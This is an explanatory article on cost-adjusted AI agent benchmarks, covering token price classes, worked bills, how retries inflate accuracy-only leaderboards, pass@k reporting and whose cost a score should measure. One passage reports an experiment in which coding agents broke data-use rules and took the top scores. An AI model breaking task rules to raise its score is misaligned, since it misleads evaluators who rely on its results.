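# Cost-adjusted AI agent benchmark scores when token prices shift

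## Tokens, prices and cost-adjusted scores

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing bugs in real software projects. Developers and buyers use it to compare agents by the share of tasks each one solves. A cost-adjusted score also accounts for what the agent spent on its attempts, usually in US dollars. Evaluators calculate this cost by multiplying the amount of text the agent's language model processed by the prices the model's provider charges for its API, the interface through which other programs use the model. Providers change these prices often, which changes an agent's cost-adjusted score even though its work on the tasks is the same, and sometimes changes its rank among other agents.

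### What happens in an agent run

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools until it completes or abandons a task. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as more of an agent the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model itself determines the next step. The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up the scaffold. The same model in two different scaffolds counts as two agents, each with its own accuracy and cost.

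Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and the bug report. The model replies with a request to open a file. The scaffold opens the file and calls the model again, sending everything from the first call plus the reply and the file's contents. The third call includes all of that plus whatever came next. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied runs of this kind in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that passes the full history unchanged into every new round.

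Providers measure text in tokens, the short pieces that a model reads and writes (a single word may take more than one). If the first call holds 10,000 tokens and each later call holds 6,000 more than the one before, the total input over n calls is 10,000n + 6,000 × n(n − 1)/2. Four calls use 76,000 input tokens and forty use about 5.1 million, so ten times as many calls use about 67 times as much input. Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential. With steady additions it is quadratic, which is still steep enough to explain what they found.

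In one study, eight models, most of them released in 2025, each attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, four times. On average, the agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model needs to answer a single-round question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem. Input tokens drove both the token count and the cost. The multiples depend on which chats and questions are compared, so their order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures.

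Token use is similar in office work. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected agent runs on more than 100,000 synthetic professional tasks. The average run had 57 model turns, 63 tool calls and 136,000 tokens. The 136,000 is probably the length of the transcript with each token counted once, because spread over 57 model calls it would leave only about 2,400 tokens per call. If the transcript grew evenly and each call re-sent it, the model would have processed close to 4 million input tokens per run.

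### The bill for one run

Providers do not charge one price for all of these tokens. Most price lists have four classes:

- Fresh input is text that the model processes at the ordinary input price.
- A cache write is input whose processing the provider also stores for reuse, usually at a somewhat higher price.
- A cache read is input for which the provider reuses stored processing, at a small fraction of the ordinary price.
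- Output is everything the model generates. It normally includes reasoning tokens, which the model produces before its visible answer and which the buyer often cannot see; Google Cloud, for instance, has a single output price for "response and reasoning".

The cost of a run is then a plain sum:

cost of a run = (fresh input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (cache reads × their price) + (output × its price)

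An OpenAI help page gives the same rule for the company's bills, which is to apply each token category's rate and then add the amounts.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent needs four calls. The first contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and task description. Each call produces 1,000 tokens of output and each tool result adds 5,000 more, so every later call adds 6,000 new tokens to the history. The scaffold also attaches a 500-token note on the remaining budget, which it doesn't cache because it rewrites the note before every call. The prices are for Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's *Pricing* page in mid-November 2026, using the cheaper of the two kinds of cache write.

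| | Fresh input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Call 2 | 500 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Call 3 | 500 | 6,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| Call 4 | 500 | 6,000 | 22,000 | 1,000 |
| All calls | 2,000 | 28,000 | 48,000 | 4,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Cost | $0.0080 | $0.1400 | $0.0096 | $0.0800 |

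The run costs $0.2376. Cache reads make up more than half of the tokens but 4% of the cost, while output makes up 5% of the tokens and a third of the cost. A total token count is therefore a poor guide to cost unless it is split by class. The shares also depend on the length of the run. If the same pattern continued for forty calls, the run would cost about $3.07, and cache reads would account for almost a third of that.

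The formula leaves out some charges. In Anthropic's worked example, Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens in a one-hour coding session, with no caching. The tokens cost $0.50, and the company's hosted agent service adds $0.08 for running time. Web searches cost another $10 per thousand, so a cost figure based only on tokens is too low for an agent that searches a lot.

Each input token belongs in only one class, but it is easy to count some tokens twice. For Claude models, Bai and colleagues define fresh input as total input minus cache reads, then charge separately for cache writes. If their total covers the whole prompt, fresh input still includes the cache writes, and the formula charges for them twice. They also report that fresh input and cache writes track each other closely through the phases of a run. They attribute this to the agent caching new material as soon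 as it arrives, but an overlap between the two counts would produce the same pattern. In the four-call run above, double counting would add 11 cents, or 47%, to the cost.

### From bills to scores

To score an agent, an evaluator runs it on every task in the benchmark and adds up the bills. There are three common ways to express the result:

- Cost per task is the total spent on all attempted tasks divided by the number attempted.
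- Accuracy per dollar is the share of tasks solved divided by the cost per task.
- Cost per solved task is the total spent on all attempted tasks, failures included, divided by the number solved.

Accuracy per dollar and cost per solved task are inverses, so they always rank agents in the same order. Here are three invented agents on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Total spent | Cost per task | Accuracy per dollar | Cost per solved task |
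|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | $200 | $2.00 | 0.40 | $2.50 |
| B | 60 | $60 | $0.60 | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| C | 55 | $90 | $0.90 | 0.61 | $1.64 |

Agent A wins on accuracy and comes last on accuracy per dollar. Agent C beats A on accuracy per dollar, yet a buyer who looks only at these two quantities has no reason to choose C, because B solves more tasks for less money. The Pareto frontier captures this. It consists of the agents for which no other agent is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on one of the two. A and B are on it and C is not. The frontier does not choose between A and B, since that depends on what the extra 20 solved tasks are worth to the buyer. (A stricter version, the convex frontier, also drops any agent that a random mix of two others would beat.)

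Definitions of the frontier vary a little. Kapoor and colleagues keep an agent on it unless another agent is *significantly* better on both accuracy and cost. C might well stay by that test, because a gap of five on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance.

Including failures in cost per solved task matters a lot because agents do not reliably notice that a task is beyond them and stop. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight models solved with 100 that all eight failed, and the models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). An average over only the successful runs would leave out most of Kimi-K2's extra token use.

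### Measured counts and chosen prices

A dollar score multiplies measured token counts by token prices. The token counts are noisy. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. But an evaluator can reduce the effect of this noise by running the agent more times.

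Sellers set token prices, and running the benchmark more times does not change that. Prices also differ widely between models. On Anthropic's list, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 80 times as much as Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With the token counts from the table, the four-call run would cost about 47 cents on Fable 5.2 and 0.6 cents on Haiku 5.5. The real gap could be wider or narrower, since the two models would not use the same number of tokens. Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) also notes in its price comparison that the price per token alone does not determine the total cost.

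Providers seem to consider each other's prices when setting these. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list for November 2026 has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its September list had GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, the same as Haiku 5.5. Two companies with different models are unlikely to have identical costs at three different sizes.

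Prices can also depend on the date or the hour. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google priced Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until 30 November and at twice that afterwards, so in a benchmark run that continued into December, the same work would cost twice as much after the change. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page has listed cached input at twice the off-peak price during peak hours.

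A large enough price change can alter how models rank in a cost-adjusted comparison. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reproduces OpenAI's accompanying chart of quality against cost per task and points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price.

Price cuts can change how the invented agents compare, even though A still solves 80 tasks with the same tokens. If the provider of A's model cuts all its prices by 60%, A matches B on accuracy per dollar. At 70%, A costs as much per task as B and solves more, so B drops off the frontier. At 80%, A costs $0.40 per task and beats both rivals on every measure in the table.

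Other price changes don't affect the order of the agents. If every provider halved all its prices, every agent's cost would halve. The order also stays the same when all the agents run on one model and its provider raises or lowers all that model's prices by the same proportion. Kapoor and colleagues compare coding agents whose costs came almost entirely from GPT-4, so they expect the cost ratios between those agents to stay stable even if model prices change.

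That expectation holds only if the prices of all token types change by the same factor, and they don't always. *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026) announced a temporary price cut on OpenAI's developer forum in August 2026. A table further down the thread shows the price per million tokens falling from $5 to $4 for input (a fifth) and from $30 to $20 for output (a third). Suppose one agent running on Sol uses a million fresh input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, and another uses 400,000 and 150,000. Each would have cost $6.50 before the cut, but after it the first costs $5.00 and the second $4.60.

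The order of agents in any ranking by cost depends partly on their behaviour and partly on the prices that applied on the day. Separating the two matters more as such rankings become more common. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton, reports cost next to accuracy, as do the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial models. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* plots a Pareto frontier of accuracy against spending.

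Developers now advertise their models on cost-adjusted performance too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model held most of the "cost-efficiency frontier" on professional work and coding evaluations, and credited training that lets the model finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Evaluators can check the token counts behind such a claim, but the cost also depends on token prices, which OpenAI sets.

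## How leaderboards that ignore cost reward retries

A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy ignores the cost of extra attempts. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that fails a task may solve it on another try. A developer can therefore raise an agent's score by having it try each task several times, without changing the model and while barely changing the scaffold.

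### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a free and perfect checker tells the agent when it has succeeded. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that stops at its first success often needs fewer than k attempts. It makes attempt number i only if the previous i − 1 all failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(i − 1). Adding these probabilities for i = 1 to k gives the expected number of attempts:

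1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(k − 1) = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

If an agent has a p = 0.3 chance of solving a task on each attempt and retries until it succeeds, up to k = 5 attempts, it solves 83% of tasks and makes 2.8 attempts on average. An accuracy-only leaderboard would show a jump from 30% to 83%.

Retries would not change accuracy per dollar if every attempt cost the same. The expected number of attempts divided by the chance of solving the task within k attempts is 1/p for any k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At p = 0.3, each solved task takes an average of 3.3 attempts, whether the agent may try once or ten times.

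In practice, some tasks are too hard for an agent however often it tries, so attempts are not independent. In the table below, agent D has a 30% chance of solving each task. Agent E has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, so it also solves 30% of tasks on average with a single attempt at each.

| Attempts allowed | D: solved | D: attempts per task | D: attempts per solved task | E: solved | E: attempts per task | E: attempts per solved task |
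|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 30% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 51% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 42% | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 66% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 47% | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 49% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 97% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 50% | 5.8 | 11.7 |

Retries help Agent E much less and cost more, because it uses every allowed attempt on the half of the problems it can't solve. Its real costs would probably be even higher, because agents tend to use more tokens on problems they fail.

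Current agents look more like E than D. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models four attempts at each of 69 long programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of tasks per attempt and 31.9% within four attempts. If every attempt had an independent 18.5% chance of success, it would have solved about 56% within four. On 38 of the tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt.

The formula also assumes that the agent knows when it has succeeded. A proof checker can guarantee this for formal mathematics, but software tests miss some bugs. Suppose that on each attempt the agent writes a correct program 30% of the time and a wrong program that still passes the tests 10% of the time. If it submits the first program that passes, five attempts give a correct answer on 69% of tasks and a wrong one on 23%. Accuracy can't exceed 75% at any budget, because only three in four passing programs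 are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues more generally that resampling can't raise accuracy above the share of passing answers that are correct.

Without tests, the agent has to choose among its own attempts, which models often do badly. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. More attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer, but the models often failed to pick that answer.

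Newer models have the same difficulty. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for 180 runs on command-line tasks that some runs had solved and others had failed. The median gap between successful and failed runs was only 0.049. An agent's decision to submit is also weak evidence of success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved the task in 44% of them.

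### The HumanEval experiment

Kapoor and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents could rank at the top of a leaderboard because of extra attempts. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent can run, but a fuller set of tests determines the score. They ran every agent five times.

They tested three published designs. LDB debugs failing code by following its execution step by step. LATS searches through a tree of alternative programs. Reflexion has the model write down why its last program failed before it tries again. All three papers reported high accuracy, but none reported cost as a headline result.

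For comparison, the team built three much simpler agents:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times and stops when a program passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.5 over the five tries.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, in the order Llama-3 8B, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B, GPT-4.

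| Agent | Mean accuracy | Mean cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

None of the published designs was significantly more accurate than warming. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and, on average, solved fewer problems than a single call to GPT-4. The elaborate designs had seemed to work because their developers compared them with single calls, but much of the gain could have come from more tries. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if they only care about which designs are innovative, because retrying raises accuracy without any new idea.

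The retry result also illustrates correlated failure. Retrying raised the score by 2.4 points and cost 30% more, whereas five independent tries, each with an 89.6% chance of success, would have solved almost every task. The retry strategy kept the temperature at zero, where a model's answers vary little.

Escalation did worse than a single call to GPT-4 because the cheap models sometimes wrote programs that passed the example tests but failed the full ones. The agent then stopped without calling GPT-4. Stroebl and colleagues later measured this effect on HumanEval and a similar benchmark. Weaker models produced false passes at a higher rate, so some could not match a single GPT-4o attempt however many times they retried. When the team also included a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

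The models and the benchmark are now outdated. GPT-4 Turbo, the version in the table, cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, more than Claude Opus 5.5 costs today. Small models now solve programming problems much harder than HumanEval's in one attempt.

The comparison between designs has held up better than the dollar amounts, because a uniform change in a model's prices doesn't change the cost ratios between agents built on it. The ratios can change if the provider changes input and output prices by different factors, but the token counts limit how much. A design that uses more of every type of token will always cost more. For example, an agent that uses 20 times as many input tokens and 10 times as many output tokens as another will cost between 10 and 20 times as much on any price list.

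Kapoor and colleagues' second set of runs gives a rough check because it repeated the experiment with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which cost three times as much for input and twice as much for output. LDB cost 2.4 times as much as warming, compared with 2.6 times in the main runs. Reflexion cost 2.1 times as much as warming (up from 1.6) and LATS 93 times (up from 55). Some of the change came from the older model behaving differently, and LATS had extreme outliers on a few tasks. The GPT-4 agents in the table kept the same order from cheapest to most expensive.

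Escalation's cost, by contrast, depends on the prices of four models from two developers, so a price cut for only one of those models would change its cost relative to warming.

### What repeated attempts buy with newer models

Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help more on harder tasks. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has since compared Reflexion and two later methods with plain retries, using three recent small models on web tasks and simulated online shopping. Every method had up to six attempts and stopped at its first success.

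Plain retries helped, but results were correlated across attempts, as usual. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on the web tasks, the first attempt solved 75% and retries raised this to 87%, using about 1.9 attempts per task. Reflexion beat plain retries in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark. On the shopping tasks, it scored 16 points higher than plain retries with GPT-5.4 nano but 4 points lower with GLM-4.7-FlashX. None of the three existing methods beat plain retries in all six combinations. The team's own method, which has a model plan how to use the remaining attempts, had a higher average score than plain retries in all six, but two of those gains could have been chance.

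These results are more favorable to reflection than the HumanEval results. However, the benchmark gives each method the same number of attempts, but not the same budget. Reflection needs extra model calls between attempts, so some of its advantage may come from higher spending.

*EvoMAS* (2026) matched token budgets instead. It reports that running SWE-agent, an open-source coding scaffold, in a loop on SWE-bench Verified raised token use from 2.7 million to 31 million but accuracy only from 70.4% to 71.4%. Its own method, which generates teams of cooperating agents, scored 7.7 points higher at a matched budget with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Complex designs need this kind of evidence, although the looped baseline looks unusually weak. In one configuration on 45 SWE-bench tasks, *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the best of four attempts scored 19.4 points above the average attempt. Fresh attempts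 can evidently gain much more than looping SWE-agent did in *EvoMAS*.

How an agent chooses among its attempts can matter more than how many it makes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five low-priced models in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* and counted the cost of every call, including calls that only judged other answers. Each model wrote up to three programs for each of 100 competitive programming problems, and the team compared ways of picking one. The totals below are out of 500 (five models, 100 problems each).

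| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three programs, the same model picks one | 376 |
| The same, but keep the first program if the model fails to pick | 437 |
| Three programs, pick by the examples given with the problem | 453 |
| At least one of the three programs is correct | 457 |

Letting the model judge its own programs made the agents more expensive and less accurate than a single attempt, mostly because the judging step often returned no choice. Using the examples to choose a program found a correct one nearly every time there was one, and cost 12% to 49% less than judging, depending on the model.

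On tasks in apps and at the command line, extra computation did not raise average accuracy. Agents can't easily undo actions in these settings, so the team had them either draft several plans and carry out only one, or review their progress every two steps. With reviews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of 160 app tasks, down from 78 without them. The results for planning are weaker evidence about planning itself, because two of the models often failed to produce a usable plan or a usable choice between plans.

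Price matters when the alternative to retrying is a better model. On 60 mathematics problems, Flash solved 46 in one attempt at 5.1 cents each. Writing three answers and judging them raised this to 52, at 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in one attempt at 10.3 cents, so retrying with Flash solved fewer problems and cost more. But Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's peak rate. DeepSeek charges about half that off-peak, which lowers the cost of retrying with Flash to 8.8 cents and puts it on the Pareto frontier. Retries improve Flash's mathematics score at either rate, but whether a buyer should prefer them to Opus depends on when the buyer runs the agent.

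*CliffCompaction* (2026) gives a similar comparison for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Three runs of Kimi K2.6 cost $91.65, three times as much as one run, and scored 4.8 points higher. A single run of a proprietary model cost $65 and scored 5.5 points higher. After the developers shortened the history that Kimi re-reads on each call, three runs cost $58.01. Retries became competitive because each run used fewer tokens, while token prices stayed the same.

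Keeping the best of repeated attempts can also select for cheating. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. In one set of 312 runs, ten broke the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. An evaluator who kept the top score from many runs would probably have kept one of these. With rule-breaking runs excluded, the best of three attempts was still reliably, but only slightly, better than a single attempt.

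### How leaderboards count attempts

Benchmark developers usually deal with retries by fixing how many attempts count towards the score. The most common measure is pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts. Pass@k, which the retry formula predicts, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports pass@1, pass@3 and the share of tasks that an agent solves on all three attempts. For many agents, that last figure is a third to a half of pass@3.

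Evaluators often run several attempts even for pass@1 and average them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) collects pass@1 figures that average five runs for its own scaffold and four for the DeepSWE coding benchmark. Averaging stops a developer from running the whole benchmark several times and submitting the luckiest run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which an agent's SWE-bench Verified score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was chosen. Kapoor and colleagues found that many published scores were higher than the best of five runs they did themselves. Selective reporting could explain this, but so could bugs or differences in set-up.

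A limit on attempts does not limit the number of model calls or the reasoning effort within each attempt. The warming agent can call GPT-4 five times on a problem, but it submits one program, so a pass@1 leaderboard counts one attempt. An agent that runs ten copies of itself in parallel and submits one answer is also counted as making one attempt. The DeepSWE figures use each model's best reasoning-effort setting, which may also be an expensive one.

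Some benchmarks limit time. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and fix bugs in interactive software, allows eight hours per task and lists the average time and dollar cost beside each pass rate. Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of tasks and took 12 minutes per task on average, while Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5% and took 102 minutes. Claude Opus 5 matched Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate at more than twice the cost. A table showing only accuracy would have made each pair look nearly equal. Leaderboards that show cost, such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, avoid this problem. Other evaluators cap the dollars an agent may spend on a run.

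Reporting of this kind is still far from universal. According to *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), research on coding agents for SWE-bench focuses almost entirely on accuracy, "treating inference cost as an afterthought". That paper keeps the scaffold fixed and studies how to divide work between models, an approach similar to that of the 2024 escalation agent.

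### Accuracy at any price

Ignoring cost can sometimes be reasonable. A researcher may want to know whether any current system can solve a problem at all, and one success in a thousand attempts is enough to show that it can. Prices also tend to fall, so a result that is too expensive to use this year may be affordable soon. AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, solved close to 0% of competition problems with a single try, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues cite this measure, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the system's ten best answers is correct. A leaderboard with a strict budget would have missed most of AlphaCode's ability.

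But a score of this kind is a ceiling only if more spending would not raise it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and their solutions were still improving at the end. The paper measures improvement in Elo points, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. Independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many random solutions beats the best of the smaller set with odds of ten to one. At large budgets, the agents improved no faster than this. But Li and colleagues found that making agents work longer on a task soon stopped helping and sometimes lowered accuracy. Their agents were older and had to get a definite answer right, whereas an Elo rating also rewards small improvements in quality.

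Readers need to know the budget behind a maximum score, whether accuracy keeps rising with spending or levels off. If it is still rising, two developers who stop at different budgets will report different maximum scores for the same agent. If it levels off, readers need results at several budgets to see that it has. A researcher who wants to measure capability regardless of cost can leave cost out of the ranking, but still has to report the number of attempts, the tokens they used and how the agent chose its final answer. The selection method matters because a pass@k score counts a task as solved if any of the k answers is right, even if the agent could not have told which one.

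## Deciding whose cost the score should measure

Before evaluators report a cost alongside an accuracy score, they have to decide whose cost it is. The same run has one cost for a particular buyer, another at published prices, and a third for the provider that serves the model. It also uses hardware time and energy. These quantities can differ several-fold and change independently, so a ranking that suits one purpose may be wrong for another.

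### Four costs of one run

Take the forty-call version of the earlier bug-fixing run, at the same list prices. The buyer's discount and the provider's figures are hypothetical.

| Cost | Amount for this run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bill | $2.45, with a negotiated 20% discount | What will this agent cost our company? |
| List price | $3.07 | What would a customer with no special terms pay? |
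| Cost to serve | $1.20 for hardware, electricity and staff | Can the provider afford to keep selling at this price? |
| Physical resources | 20 minutes on one AI chip, 0.4 kWh | How much computation does the task take? |

If Anthropic halved its list price, the buyer's bill would probably fall, but the provider's costs and the chip time would stay the same. A new contract would change only the buyer's bill. Faster serving software would reduce the chip time and the provider's costs, but the buyer's bill would stay the same until the provider changed its prices.

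Some buyers pay prices very different from the list price. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) collects examples from surveys, company statements and the trade press. Under agreements from August 2025, US federal agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for Government for $1 per agency, and Gemini for Government for $0.47. These are flat-fee subscriptions rather than API prices, so one more task adds nothing to the bill. Some companies reserve computing capacity in advance, so their cost per task depends on how much of that capacity they use.

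Most benchmarks use list prices because anyone can look them up, but the evaluator still has to decide which discounts to include. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, prices every input token at the full rate to make the models comparable. Its agents cost an average of $1.60 per run by this method, but the actual cost was lower because 68% of their input tokens were cached. On the forty-call run, the same method would give $21.20 instead of $3.07. Leaving out the caching discount keeps the comparison fair only if caching saves each agent about the same share of its cost.

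Outsiders rarely know what a provider spends to serve a model, and its prices may or may not cover that cost. Evaluators can measure something close to it when they run a model on their own hardware. *ServerBench* (2026) tests coding agents on designing software for serving language models. It estimates the cost of the agents' development work at API prices, which ranged from $1.64 to $126.98 depending on the agent and the model being served. For the finished servers, it measures time used on GPUs, the chips that run the models. Jarmak recommends reporting development and serving costs separately because they are used to answer different questions. Spending $100 on an agent to design a server may be worthwhile if the server then runs for a year on fewer GPUs.

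### Model evaluation and downstream evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the confusion about cost to conflating two kinds of evaluation. Researchers use model evaluation to answer the scientific question of which changes to a model's architecture or training data improve it. Developers use downstream evaluation to decide which model or agent to buy for a product.

They advise against measuring cost in dollars when evaluating models, for two reasons. Researchers expect a benchmark measurement to stay the same over time, but prices tend to fall. Researchers also want models to compete on equal terms, and a large provider may have lower costs because of its scale. Model researchers therefore usually compare accuracy with the number of parameters or the computation used in training.

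Neither objection applies to a purchase. A buyer wants the comparison to change when a price falls by half, and still saves money if a provider is cheap because it is large. Kapoor and colleagues consider it counterproductive to hold this kind of evaluation fixed over time, and they warn that substitutes for dollars, such as parameter counts, can mislead buyers.

A buyer with a cap on deployment cost may not need a full ranking, because the order of the agents above the cap doesn't matter to them. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) studies how to choose a software engineering agent under such a cap when each test run also costs money. It checks whether the chosen agent is affordable and whether its accuracy is statistically distinguishable from that of the best affordable rival.

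The distinction is sound, but parameter count and training computation are poor measures for a scientific comparison of agents. Two agents built on the same model have identical values for both, even if one makes fifty times as many model calls. Researchers who compare agent designs need to measure what each agent does during a run.

Kapoor and colleagues themselves used dollars to investigate a scientific question in their HumanEval experiment. But nearly all the spending was on GPT-4, so the cost was effectively a token count with output weighted more heavily than input. In a comparison across models from different companies, the result would also have depended on each company's pricing.

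Some researchers report both dollar costs and token counts. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, gives its total API spending in dollars but compares efficiency in tokens per sample. It describes tokens as a model-agnostic proxy for computation. That is only roughly true, since a token takes more computation on a large model than on a small one.

### Purposes that fit neither category

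A policy analyst who tracks AI progress may need costs in dollars even without buying anything. If the analyst wants to know how many people could afford to use a dangerous capability, the list price on each date is the right measure, and changes in that price are the result of interest. Prices are weaker evidence of how efficient the technology has become. OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna made that model much more affordable, but the reason could have been better serving software, a thinner profit margin or pressure from a rival.

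The analyst also has to decide whether to hold capability constant or follow whichever model is currently best. Costa cites an estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by a median factor of about 50 a year through 2024. He adds that prices per token levelled off in 2025 and have since risen for frontier models. Both trends can hold because the best model can become more expensive while last year's performance becomes cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues' premise that costs fall over time is therefore safer for a fixed level of capability than for the current best model.

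A laboratory that compares versions of its own agent is doing both science and product development. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to a coding agent on a small budget, shows the score and the recorded model cost for every evaluation, because a lower cost may be the team's goal. If both versions run on the same outside model, the team can apply one price list to both and attribute any difference to its own changes.

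List prices work less well for a company that trains and sells the model. If its new version used the same number of tokens at the same list price but needed half the chip time, a comparison at list price would show no improvement, even though the company had halved a large part of its costs. For internal comparisons, the company should use what it spends to serve the model. Outsiders can't check that figure, so a published comparison also needs token counts and list prices.

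A buyer who signs a two-year contract needs to know the cost in dollars, but today's list prices may not apply for long. In Costa's example, a company chooses an agent to resolve internal tickets, using list prices from July 2026 and illustrative token counts and success rates. An agent on Claude Sonnet 5 resolves 75% of tickets at $0.32 per resolved ticket, and one on Luna resolves 45% at $0.29. The company might reasonably pay three cents more per resolved ticket for the higher success rate. But OpenAI cut Luna's price at the end of that month, which would have lowered the Luna agent's cost per resolved ticket to about $0.06. A company that had just committed to Sonnet for two years would have missed most of the saving.

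The buyer should therefore compare agents at the prices in the contract, then repeat the comparison with cheaper rivals to see how much the commitment could cost. Usage is just as uncertain, and a guaranteed price per token would not protect the buyer if usage grows. According to Costa, Uber's chief technology officer said in May 2026 that the company had used up its AI budget for the year by April, after giving coding agents to about 5,000 engineers. Heavy users spent $500 to $2,000 a month each, and Uber introduced a monthly cap of $1,500 per employee.

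### Matching the benchmark to the buyer's workload

Even the right cost measure can mislead if the benchmark uses an agent differently from how the buyer will. Kapoor and colleagues showed this with NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about entire novels. They compared two ways of answering with GPT-4 on its multiple-choice part, which covers 88 novels and has about 2,300 questions.

The long-context approach puts the whole novel into the model's prompt. The retrieval approach first builds a searchable index of the novel, then gives the model only ten passages of 1,000 characters for each question. The two were almost equally accurate, at 67.8% for long context and 67.9% for retrieval. Their relative cost, at May 2024 prices, depended on how the questions arrived.

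| Workload | Retrieval | Long context | Long context ÷ retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions about each novel asked together | $52.80 | $99.80 | 1.9 |
| One question about a new novel | $0.051 | $1.115 | 22 |
| All 2,300 questions asked separately | $52.80 | about $2,590 | 49 |

NovelQA batches all its questions about a novel, so the long-context model has to process each novel only once. Users of a question-answering bot usually ask one question at a time, and without caching the model has to process the whole novel for each question. Retrieval costs about 3 cents to index a novel and 2 cents per question, whether questions are batched or asked singly. The cost gap between the two methods is widest in the last row because retrieval can reuse its index.

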